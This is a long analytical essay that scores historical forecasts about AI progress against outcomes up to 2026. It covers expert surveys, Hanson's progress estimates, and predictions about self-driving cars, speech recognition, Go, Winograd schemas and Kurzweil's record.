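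The table gives the median years for each group, together with the Dartmouth, AGI-09 and Oxford polls. The last column draws a straight line between the dates for 10% and 50% and reads off the chance by the end of 2026. (For the Oxford poll the line starts from zero in 2011, and for Dartmouth the figure is the share of the audience whose date would have passed.)

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance by end of 2026 |
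|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth anniversary, 2006 | 123 | – | – | – | 7% |
| AGI-09 (Turing test) | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 | 22% |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 | 9% |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 15% |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 19% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 18% |
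| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 13% |
| All four 2012–13 groups | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 19% |

Journalists usually quoted the overall median of 2040 for a 50% chance. That figure is weighted towards people at the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the replies. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. More than two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. Müller and Bostrom also left "never" answers out of the averages. These made up 4% of answers to the 50% question and 16.5% of answers to the 90% question, so counting them would move the 90% median later than 2075.

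The most useful figures come from the 100 most-cited authors. Open Philanthropy notes that, with this group as the one exception, the surveys asked few AI scientists, asked mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI, or had no objective rule for choosing people. But only 29 of the 100 replied, and those who found the question silly were probably less likely to answer. The median forecast from those who replied was ten years later than that of the AGI researchers, which gives a rough idea of how much a special interest in AGI affects a forecast. The two groups differed more about what would happen after a machine could do most jobs. The AGI researchers gave a 90% chance that a machine greatly surpassing people would follow within 30 years, while the most-cited authors gave 50%.

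No machine can yet do most human professions, so all these groups score well so far. The 170 people together gave a 19% probability that one would by now, for a Brier score of 0.04, compared with a score of 0.19 for Legg. These scores are only an early test, because most of the forecast probability falls after 2026.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which kinds of research would contribute most, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience with 42% each. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which turned out to matter most for language models, came fourth, fifth and sixth with 40%, 37% and 36%. Some evidence for neural networks was already available to respondents, because one had won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin shortly before the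 poll began. The methods people chose showed no relevant connection with the dates they gave, which suggests that few of them had worked out a date from a particular way of building AI.

### Hanson's fraction of the way

Robin Hanson distrusted asking people directly for a date. He was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 before becoming an economist, and in August 2012 he returned to a conference on probability in AI where he had a paper. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he asked how far the field had come in twenty years, as a share of the distance from its starting point to human ability. He guessed 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration, and a few others who had been in the field that long roughly agreed.

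If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and keeps up the same pace, the time remaining is

20 × (1 − f) / f years

This gives 180 years at 10% and 380 years at 5%. Hanson concluded that there was probably at least a century to go, "and maybe a great many centuries". He kept asking people until 2017. These are some of their answers, with the dates they imply.

| Researcher | Field | Covered in 20 years | Human level by |
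|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language processing | 20% | 2093 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 2192 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10%, speeding up | 2196 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 2392 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | under 1% | after 3990 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | under 1%, speeding up | after 3990 |
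| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | after 5990 |

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the remaining answers, including those of two researchers who thought that constraint satisfaction, finding values that obey a set of rules, had passed human level decades earlier. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates a median of 372 years from 2020 using all the answers.

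Asking about past progress made sense because researchers know what happened in their own field over twenty years but have no special knowledge of the next fifty. The questioner could then make the forecast from their answers. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that researchers said thirty or forty years when asked for a date, but their accounts of past progress implied centuries. One possible explanation was that Hanson's few respondents came from slow fields or were hard to impress. Hanson preferred the longer figure, and in *The Age of Em* (2016) he estimated that it would take two to four centuries for half of AI's subfields to reach human level.

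The method has clearly failed for language, where it gives 2093 from Cardie's answer and 2196 from Kautz's. As of 2026, models converse, translate and answer questions fluently. They also explain things in plain language, which should have taken until about the year 6000 according to Husfeldt's figure. The result for analogy is more disputed. Taylor Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 solved many analogy problems at least as well as students did, but Martha Lewis and Mitchell then showed that it did much worse when they altered the problems. Dollar's answer about grasping has held up best, since robots still handle objects clumsily.

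The calculation assumes a steady pace, and even a modest acceleration would greatly shorten the estimate. Suppose a field has covered 10% of the distance in 20 years, and from then on its pace doubles every five years. It covers the rest in about 23 years instead of 180. If it has covered only 5%, it needs about 29 years instead of 380. Hanson asked about acceleration, and at first people told him there was none. From 2014 some began to report it, and in 2015 and 2016 three of them dated it to the previous few years, when deep learning was spreading. AI Impacts put much the same question to a larger group of researchers in 2016 and got a median of 36 years. The eight who had spent at least 20 years in their field, and so were averaging over many slow years that newcomers had not seen, gave answers that implied 142 years.

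In a later conversation with AI Impacts, Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He doubted that progress would be "lumpy", meaning that a few large steps would account for much of it. That is a reasonable expectation for most technologies, but the transformer was a fairly large step, and increased spending on computing made a long series of smaller steps add up to rapid progress.

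Hanson also treated AI as separate subfields that progress independently. He asked people to judge their field as they had conceived it twenty years before, so that they could not redefine it to fit its successes. That removed one bias, but it also hid the possibility that a method from elsewhere would overtake the field. Researchers had worked separately on translation, summarising, answering questions and representing knowledge, and then one kind of model, trained to predict text, improved at all of them together. Shanahan's estimate of 10% for his specialty and Mitchell's of 5% for hers did not include work on graphics cards or image recognition, which turned out to matter more.

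The least secure part of the method is the endpoint, because estimating that a field has come 10% of the way requires knowing the whole distance, which nobody knew. Cardie and Kautz, who both worked on language, gave 20% and 10%, a small difference that moves the projected date by a century. Peter Norvig of Google gave no percentage. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years and that deeper question answering still had far to go, which is a more accurate description of what a researcher could know.

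Hanson's favourite demonstration at the 2012 conference shows how hard it was to judge how far AI still had to go. A program watched short videos and described them in sentences. Human judges thought that 26.7% of the sentences were true and 7.9% described something important. Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive, once you understand just how hard the problem is". He was right about the difficulty, but two years later neural networks were writing much better captions for photographs.

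If Hanson's estimate is read as a median wait of 180 to 380 years, with the same chance every year, it implies a 2.5–5% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026. If human-level AI has not arrived by then, his Brier score is below 0.003, the best of any forecast from these years that comes with a calculation. However, language, the field for which his respondents gave some of their highest percentages, reached the endpoint he set well over half a century early.

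## Forecasts about particular tasks: driving, speech, Go and language, 2004 to 2015

Forecasts about single tasks give the clearest scores, because it is much easier to tell when a car has driven itself across a city, or when a program has beaten the best players at a game, than how far a whole field is from human ability. The best-documented forecasts from these years concern driving, speech recognition, the board game Go and understanding ordinary sentences.

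### A left turn across traffic

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, a book about which jobs computers would take. *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (Levy and Murnane, 2005) summarised the book's argument that a computer can replace a person at a task if programmers can put the necessary information into a form the computer can use and write rules for processing it.

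Some rules are deductive, such as the checks an airport kiosk makes before it prints a boarding pass. Others are inductive, estimated from past cases. Statisticians at the US mortgage company Fannie Mae used old loans to work out how fourteen items on an application form predict default. Levy and Murnane thought some tasks were beyond both kinds of rule, such as writing a convincing legal brief or turning a truck left across oncoming traffic. The driver combines the sights and sounds of the street with the feel of the brake pedal and the steering wheel, and can't explain how. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "We can know more than we can tell".

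They considered machines that learn, listing neural networks among the sources of inductive rules, but underestimated what such rules could do. They also hedged their forecast. In a passage of the book quoted in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, they wrote that putting a driver's knowledge into software was "at present" enormously difficult, and that computers "cannot easily substitute for humans" in jobs like driving.

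In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a 142-mile race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The best one got a little over seven miles, so Levy and Murnane's judgement looked sound when their book came out. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock town, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules alongside one another and cars with human drivers, and six of them finished. The qualifying rounds included left turns across moving traffic, the task in Levy and Murnane's example, so machines could do it under controlled conditions three years after the book appeared.

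The engineers avoided the need for tacit knowledge. The leading cars of 2007 carried laser scanners that measured distances directly, and their programmers then hand-wrote many of the rules for crossing a junction. Levy and Murnane had assumed that software would have to judge the size and position of every object from a "wall of images and sounds", as a person does.

### From test drives to a taxi service

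Google hired several engineers from these races and began building a car for ordinary roads in 2009. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, first asked the team to drive 100,000 miles on public roads, which took less than a year. They then chose ten routes of 100 miles each around the San Francisco Bay Area, including mountain bends and city streets. A trip did not count if the driver touched the wheel or the brakes. The team completed all ten in a year and a half.

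This demonstration was impressive but provided little evidence about safety. If a car drives n miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less often than about 3 times in n miles. At that confidence level, a thousand miles without a failure rule out only a car that fails more than about once every 330 miles. Even this overstates the evidence, because the team could repeat a route until the car succeeded. Human drivers in America are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so showing by the same rule that a machine is no worse would take about 300 million miles without a death.

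Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, estimated around 2013 that the car could go about 50,000 miles on motorways without a major mistake if nobody intervened, and said "You would never accept it". At that rate, a private owner might see one such mistake in four years, while a fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would make about 1,000 a year.

Other people who had seen the cars work were readier to name a date.

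| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999: cars drive themselves on long-distance roads with built-in sensors by 2009, and on nearly all roads by 2019 | Nobody built such roads on any scale |
| General Motors, 2008: driverless cars on the road by 2018 | None on sale by then; the company stopped funding its driverless taxis in December 2024 |
| Sergey Brin, 2012: ordinary people can use one within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, three years late |
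| Nissan, 2013: several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | None on sale by then |
| Elon Musk, December 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

Brin came closest, perhaps because he said only that people would be able to use such a car, not buy one. A taxi company can keep its cars within a district it has mapped in detail, avoid bad weather, and have staff on call for when a car meets a situation it can't handle, while a private buyer expects the car to go anywhere.

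The optimists were usually confident because the cars already coped with nearly everything they met. But each kind of rare event, such as a fallen tree or a policeman waving traffic through a red light, needs its own solution or a system that generalises well, and there are so many kinds that cars often meet one. By the end of 2022 companies were scaling back their promises, as the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out in a talk the following spring. Argo AI, a driverless-car firm backed by Ford and Volkswagen, had closed.

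The technology recovered, and in February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. That is still small compared with Uber, which handles as many rides and deliveries worldwide about every 15 minutes. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had covered 127 million miles without a driver, and by the company's count they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers on the same roads. In May 2025 Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. About two million Americans still drive heavy trucks for a living.

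Levy and Murnane were thus badly wrong about whether a machine could make the turn, but for two decades they were right that computers would not replace many drivers. The enthusiasts were right that a machine could make the turn but expected it to replace drivers too soon, usually by three to eight years where the predicted event has happened at all. Writing a legal brief, Levy and Murnane's other example, took machines longer to learn than driving but became widely available sooner. In 2004 no program could do it and no contest measured progress towards it, but by 2026 anyone could get a passable draft from a chatbot. A lawyer can correct the mistakes in a draft, whereas a driverless car has to be right every time.

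### The death of speech recognition

Levy and Murnane also noted that callers to MIT's switchboard could already say a name and have software connect them, because the software knew to expect a first name and a surname. Ordinary conversation was much harder, and in 2010 the writer Robert Fortner argued that computers had stopped getting better at recognizing it.

Fortner's essay, *Rest in Peas* (2010), was based on a graph of results from the US standards institute, NIST. Computers' accuracy at recognising conversational speech had risen through the 1990s and then levelled off at about 80% in 2001, while people achieved as much as 98%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found no improvement when they checked in 2006, although computers had become much faster and Google had published word counts from a trillion words of text that year. DARPA had moved its funding elsewhere, and Fortner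 wrote that NIST had stopped testing.

Fortner thought the cause was that speech programs don't use the meanings of words. They rely on how likely words are to follow one another, which is enough to show that "serve as the inspiration" is more probable than "serve as the installation". But when the meaning of a sentence depends on a rare word, they tend to replace it with a common one that sounds similar. Attempts to supply the meaning had failed too. Microsoft's MindNet linked each word in a dictionary to the words in its definitions. Given "The driver struck the ball", it could identify the driver as a kind of golf club, but not as a motorist who might have crashed into a party. Microsoft shelved it in 2005. Turing had hoped that machines would become intelligent by learning to understand speech. Fortner wrote that they had achieved neither, and it now seemed that they would have to become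 intelligent first.

The programmer Jeff Atwood, a founder of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, continued the argument a month later in *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, a post on his blog Coding Horror. When he said "balloon boy" to the Google app on his phone, it searched for "blue boy". YouTube's automatic captions turned "Light exerts force on matter" into "like the search for some matter". He concluded that computers were desperately far from recognising unrestricted speech.

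Atwood's own best example showed improvement. In 2004, Mike Bliss read a 63-word poem to his computer, which got 16 of the words wrong. When he tried again in 2008, after five minutes of training the software to his voice, it got two wrong. The error rate fell from 25% to 3% in four years, during the supposed plateau. One man reading slowly is an easier case than two people chatting on the telephone, but the result should have made Atwood doubt that progress had stopped. He reported it but said it was probably still not good enough.

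People in the industry objected at once. EconLog (2010) cited a reply by Jeff Foley, who argued that speech recognition was still improving. A reader told Atwood that language researchers disputed Fortner's 80% figure for programs that analyse grammar, and put the best ones at 88% to 95%. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* compared Fortner's argument to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't reach the moon. The complaint about HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was fair, but the comparison did not address Fortner's claim that the curve was flat. A better answer was that IBM's entry in a 2004 US government evaluation made about a fifth fewer errors on telephone conversations than the previous year's best system.

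Older speech recognition systems modelled the sound of each piece of a word with a mixture of bell curves. In 2011 a team at Microsoft replaced these mixtures with a deep neural network and tested it on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers.

| System | Words wrong on Switchboard |
|---|---|
| Older method, trained on 309 hours of speech (2011) | 27.4% |
| Deep network, trained on the same 309 hours (2011) | 18.5% |
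| IBM (2015) | 8.0% |
| Microsoft (2016) | 5.9% |
| Professional transcribers, measured by Microsoft (2016) | 5.9% |
| Microsoft (2017) | 5.1% |

The older method needed about 2,000 hours of speech to do as well as the network did with 309. Computers matched professional transcribers on this test six and a half years after Fortner declared the field dead. Fortner gave no date or odds. If "dead" meant a 10% chance of computers doing this within ten years, his Brier score is 0.81.

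Switchboard covers only one kind of speech, and here too, success on a well-known test did not mean that the product worked for everyone. In 2020 Stanford researchers tested systems from five large companies on recorded interviews and found that they got 19% of words wrong for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers.

Optimists also misjudged speech. In his 1999 book, Kurzweil, who had founded a speech-recognition company, predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictation. The software was not good enough by then, and most people kept typing even after it was. Atwood's second argument explains this better than the accuracy figures do. He pointed out that people ramble when they speak, that a toolbar button is quicker than a spoken command, and that an office full of people talking to their computers would be unbearable. Voice assistants have since become common in kitchens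 and cars, where people's hands are busy, but are less common at desks.

### Why a flat curve is weak evidence of a limit

Fortner had good grounds for saying that the approach of the previous two decades "has hit a dead end", and the next advance did come from a different approach. But he blamed the problem itself for the failure of one method. People transcribe conversation almost perfectly, so it can be done. He argued that the sound alone doesn't carry enough information. That may be true, but listeners get the rest from knowing what people tend to say, and a machine can learn a great deal of that from text.

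He also counted the end of funding and testing as evidence of a limit. Sponsors may leave a field because it has reached its limit, but ending funding also slows progress, and ending testing hides whatever progress continues. By contrast, *Talking to the TV*, a 2012 post on Mark Liberman's blog Language Log, reported that gradual improvements in speech and language technology had "passed a threshold" at which people found them useful.

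A plateau is much better evidence of a limit when somebody can explain the limit without referring to the plateau. Some plateaus last, such as the one in processor clock speeds, but engineers had predicted that one from a known physical cause. Nobody could give a comparable reason why speech recognizers should always get one word in five wrong.

### A bet about Go

Progress in computer Go also plateaued twice. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A player has about 200 possible moves on a typical turn, compared with fewer than 40 in chess. It is also hard for a program to tell who is winning, because that depends on which groups of stones will survive.

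Deep Blue's chess victory in May 1997 made people wonder when a computer would beat the best Go players. That August, players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game based on an idea of Robin Hanson's, gave a computer about a 60% chance of becoming Go champion before 2020, as Finney (1997) reported on a mailing list. A computer did so before the deadline, which gives their forecast a Brier score of 0.16.

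The same year, the software developer Darren Cook asked Go enthusiasts when a program would reach *shodan*, the rank of a strong amateur. John Tromp, a computer scientist who played at about that level, thought their answers were too optimistic. He bet Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011.

For years the bet looked safe. Processors kept getting faster, but computer-go.info explains that this did little for Go, because the best programs could not make good use of the extra speed. In 2006 several researchers found a method that could. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, describe how this method, Monte Carlo tree search, works:

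- The program picks a promising line of moves from the current position.
- It plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
- It records only who won, and updates the win rate of every move that led there.
- It adds a new position to its tree of possibilities and starts again.

If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time, and after move B only 54%, A is probably better. The program never has to evaluate a position, and more computing power lets it average over more games.

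Tromp won his match in London in December 2010 by four games to none, and Cook lost the money. In January 2012 Tromp lost a rematch to a different program, Zen, by three games to one, so the forecast Cook had backed was only about a year early. Cook might have won the bet if Zen had played in 2010. Its results on an online Go server suggested that it could already beat Tromp then, but its author kept it out of the match. Tromp had also improved by about two ranks since 1997.

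The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) expressed regret at Zen's success. The blogger had hoped that nobody could build a strong Go program without first learning how people think. Allen and Greaves had made the same assumption about intelligence in general, and in Go it had already failed. The post also suggested that the same version of Zen might become world champion with a few hundred or thousand times as much computing, which turned out to be much too simple.

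### Hsu's arithmetic

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that within ten years a machine could play Go at world-champion level using the method that had won at chess, searching an enormous number of positions. Unusually, he explained how he reached his forecast.

If each player has b possible moves, looking d moves ahead means examining b^d positions. For Go, with b = 200 and d = 12, that is about 4 × 10²⁷. Chess programs cut the number to b^(d/2) by abandoning a move once they have found a better one. They also use null-move pruning, in which the program skips its own turn in the search and drops the line if a shallower search still puts it well ahead. Hsu estimated that the two methods together reduce the number to about b^(d/4), which for Go is 200³, or 8 million.

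Each of those 8 million positions might need up to a million further steps to determine which stones would survive, for a total of 8 × 10¹² steps. Deep Blue had searched 200 million positions a second. Hsu expected a 100-fold speedup from putting the whole machine on one modern chip, another 100-fold from running 480 such chips together, and another 100-fold from ten years of Moore's law. Together, these would allow more than 10¹⁴ positions a second, enough to finish the calculation in under a tenth of a second.

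Go programmers found the weak step in Hsu's argument within days. In *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, a mailing-list thread started by Shriver (2007), Erik van der Werf wrote that he had tried null-move pruning in his own Go program. It shrank the search but "consistently made the program play weaker". Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, a leading Go program, explained that threats in Go can take a long time to develop, so the shallower search misses them. Hsu had also written that Monte Carlo methods "won't play a significant role" in beating the best players on the full board. One programmer said Hsu lost credibility with that sentence, but another thought it was accurate because nobody had shown otherwise.

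In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in all three games. Hsu's deadline was October 2017. If his "I believe" means 75%, he scores 0.06, better than almost anyone else who made a public forecast about Go.

AlphaGo did not work as Hsu had predicted. DeepMind trained one neural network to suggest likely moves, using 30 million positions from games between strong players, and improved it by having it play against itself. A second network learned to estimate the chance of winning from a position. AlphaGo then used both networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. DeepMind reported that in its first match against a professional, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, whereas Hsu had expected a million times more.

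AlphaGo ran on many graphics processors, and nobody could have trained its networks in a reasonable time without them. So Hsu was right that growing computing power would let computers master Go in about ten years. But he was wrong about how that power would be used, and the method he dismissed on a hunch was part of the solution, so his accurate date is weak evidence for his argument.

### Coulom's ten years

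In May 2014 a *Wired* reporter asked Coulom, who knew as much about computer Go as anyone, when a machine would beat a top professional without a handicap. He guessed maybe ten years, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. AlphaGo did it 22 months later. If he meant an even chance within ten years, with the same chance every year, he gave about a 12% chance of it happening that soon, so his Brier score is 0.78.

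In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. To put his guess in context, the table gives some of the smallest handicaps at which programs had beaten professionals around that time.

| Year | Program | Professional | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan | 9 |
| 2010 | MogoTW | Catalin Taranu | 7 |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki | 4 |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida | 4 |
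| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda | 4 |
| 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui | 0 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 0 |

After falling quickly, the handicap had been stuck at four stones for two years when Coulom spoke. In July 2014 Schaeffer and colleagues also noted that progress had slowed, and said only that programs would "eventually" match the best players. But a straight line through the results from 2008 to 2012 reaches a handicap of zero in 2015, and a line through all five results up to 2014 reaches it in 2017. The Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and expected programs to overtake people in about four years, which was one year too early. The results come from only a few games against opponents of different strengths, and it is easy to find a line that happens to fit afterwards, although Yamashita drew his beforehand.

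After the first match, Google Research wrote in *AlphaGo* that experts had expected the achievement to take at least another ten years. That was true of Coulom, but nobody had surveyed the field, and other experts were more hopeful. Gelly, Kocsis and other leading researchers, including DeepMind's David Silver, wrote in *The grand challenge of computer Go* (2012) that programs were "beginning to challenge top professional players".

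A specific warning also came seven months after Coulom's guess, in December 2014, when Chris Maddison and three colleagues, including Silver, trained a twelve-layer network to predict experts' moves. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the network did no search but played as well as a strong program that simulated a million positions per move. Anybody who combined the network with search could expect a large improvement. Coulom could not have known this in May, or how many people and processors Google was about to put to work on a problem that small teams had been studying in their spare time.

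### Sentences with one word changed

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of language that he hoped would be harder to trick than Turing's. One question gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and asks what is too big. People can easily tell that it's the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. He named such pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972.

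The two versions share almost every word, so a program should not be able to answer by noticing which words tend to occur together. Levesque and his colleagues also wanted the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that searching a great deal of text would not help much. They set no date for a program to pass, but they argued that it would have to know something about trophies and suitcases and reason from that knowledge.

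The test worked as intended at first, and the best program at a 2016 contest scored 58%, short of the 90% needed to win a $25,000 prize. In 2019 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI took a language model trained on web pages, books and news and trained it further on tens of thousands of similar questions. It scored 90% on the original set and 79% on their own, harder set, on which people scored 94%. In 2022 several of the test's long-standing supporters published a paper called *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

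The test lasted eight years. Its designers' central assumption, that large amounts of text would not help a program pass, turned out to be false. Text did help when a program used it to train a network instead of searching it for matching phrases. The supporters concluded that machines had passed without general common sense, and the lower score on the harder questions supports this conclusion. Koch and Tononi's assumption about describing pictures had failed in much the same way.

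Geoffrey Hinton, whose students had started the deep learning boom, was more optimistic. In May 2015 he told *The Guardian* that computers might have common sense within a decade. In 2025 models could answer nearly all of Levesque's questions and explain their answers, though they still occasionally made mistakes that a child would not make. Hinton's forecast was roughly right, and much closer to the truth than most people expected when he made it.

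### Marcus's ladder

Marcus, then at New York University, was the best-known doubter. In November 2012, weeks after a deep network won the main image-recognition contest, he wrote in *The New Yorker* that deep learning was a better ladder, "but a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". He said it had no obvious way to represent causes or make logical inferences, would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling" or "identical to", and was far from combining knowledge of what objects are with knowledge of what people use them for.

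The sentence about the ladder is too vague to score, since "doesn't necessarily" rules nothing out, but the list is more useful. His doubt about logical inference has held up worst, because language models now prove theorems that defeated mathematicians. Models also explain causes and the uses of objects well enough that people rely on them for repairs and medical questions. His doubt about family relations held up longer than one might expect. In 2023 researchers found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of attempts, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%, which shows that it had not fully grasped what "mother" means.

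Marcus kept to his view as the field advanced. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he granted considerable progress in speech, images and games, but argued that deep learning needed other techniques to reach AGI. He also wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. This differs from Fortner's mistake, because no curve was flat in 2018 and Marcus was predicting a plateau rather than observing one. GPT-3 appeared two years later. In 2022 he used the wall in the title of an essay, and several heads of AI companies ridiculed it. In Fortune (2025), he argued that the steady gains from larger models were only an observed trend, which might stop just as Moore's law had slowed.

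That is a reasonable warning about any trend, but it was a poor forecast. Between 2018 and 2026, models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing famous proofs. A reader who expected progress to stop soon after 2018 would have been wrong about nearly every task that anyone measured.

Marcus did better when his forecasts were about reliability. In *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, from the mid-2010s, when he was running the start-up Geometric Intelligence, he said that we were "nowhere near" a system that could summarise an article "in a way that you trust". Language models could write fluent summaries by about 2020, but trustworthy ones took longer. In October 2025 European public broadcasters reported that 45% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news had at least one significant problem, often with their sources. Answering questions about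 current events is harder than summarising a page somebody provides, and models have improved since, but the delay resembles the one in driving. A system that is right most of the time makes a good demonstration, but users who can't tell which answers are wrong still have to check them all.

Marcus can also point out that the most successful systems are not pure neural networks. AlphaGo combined networks with tree search, a classical technique. The mathematical results of 2026 depended on Lean, a program that checks proofs by fixed logical rules, and commercial models routinely write and run ordinary code to do arithmetic. If these count as the other techniques he called for, he was right that deep learning would need them. But he had expected them to supply the reasoning, and in the 2026 proofs the network found the argument and Lean checked it.

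## Earlier attempts to score these forecasts, and why they disagree

Others have graded long lists of old forecasts, most often Ray Kurzweil's. His record is 86% correct by one count and 7% by another. The graders agree about most of the facts, but they used different lists of predictions and different standards for success.

### From 94% to 7%

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil answered that he had made 108 predictions for that year, and that 102 (94%) were correct or would be within a few years, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). By October he had divided the same book's forecasts for 2009 into 147 predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct",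 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups add up to 127 of 147, or 86%.

By "essentially correct" Kurzweil meant that he expected the prediction to come true in the next year or two, so he was giving old predictions credit based on new ones. He argued that his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries, so an error of a few years still supports his view. In a film he made, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029, which loses him his bet with Mitch Kapor, and then passes in 2033. The argument is a reasonable defence of a long-range forecast about AI. It is much weaker for ten-year forecasts about consumer gadgets, because few people doubted that most of these would arrive eventually, and the difficulty was predicting when.

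He also interpreted his own predictions generously. He marked correct his prediction that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" because people carry devices in their pockets, and cited a travel jacket with 18 pockets as one example. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he approached that number by counting each processor core as a computer. He marked his forecast that people would dictate most text "partially correct", while conceding that they did not dictate most of it.

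John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American* who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, complained that Kurzweil objected to literal readings but relied on exact wording when it helped him. Kurzweil defended a prediction about displays built into glasses by pointing out that he had never said they would be common. He also stood by his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be commonly used, although a 2008 market survey projected that they would reach only about 6% of the non-memory market by 2015.

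Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used volunteer graders for *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). Nine volunteers graded 172 of Kurzweil's statements about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their grades, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A separate group, recruited through a site called Youtopia, graded more harshly, and its figures were 30% and 57% respectively. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

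Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (Armstrong, 2020), 34 volunteers graded 105 statements, and about half of their grades were "false". They were unanimous on only five statements about virtual reality or lifelike telephone calls, all of which they graded "false".

Dan Luu's 7% comes from a different list. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86% figure in an article and linked to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded that list as it stood when the article appeared and found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could judge were correct. About 40 of its predictions are for 2019 and only about 15 are for 2009, the year the 86% figure covers.

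| Predictions | Grader | What counts as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 for 2009 | Kurzweil, January 2010 | Correct, or expected within a few years | 94% |
| 147 for 2009 | Kurzweil, October 2010 | Correct, or expected within a year or two | 86% |
| 147 for 2009 | Kurzweil, October 2010 | Entirely correct | 78% |
| 172 for 2009 | Armstrong's volunteers | True or weakly true | 42% |
| 172 for 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | True or weakly true | 30% |
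| 105 for 2019 | Armstrong's volunteers | True or weakly true | 24% |
| 105 for 2019 | Armstrong's volunteers | True | 12% |
| 59, mostly for 2019 | Luu | True as written | 7% |

The largest drop, from 78% to 42%, comes from replacing Kurzweil with other graders, even though they also accepted "weakly true". Moving from the predictions for 2009 to those for 2019 lowers the score by another 18 points, and refusing partial credit lowers it by 12 more. The volunteers' strictest figure for 2019 differs from Luu's by only five points.

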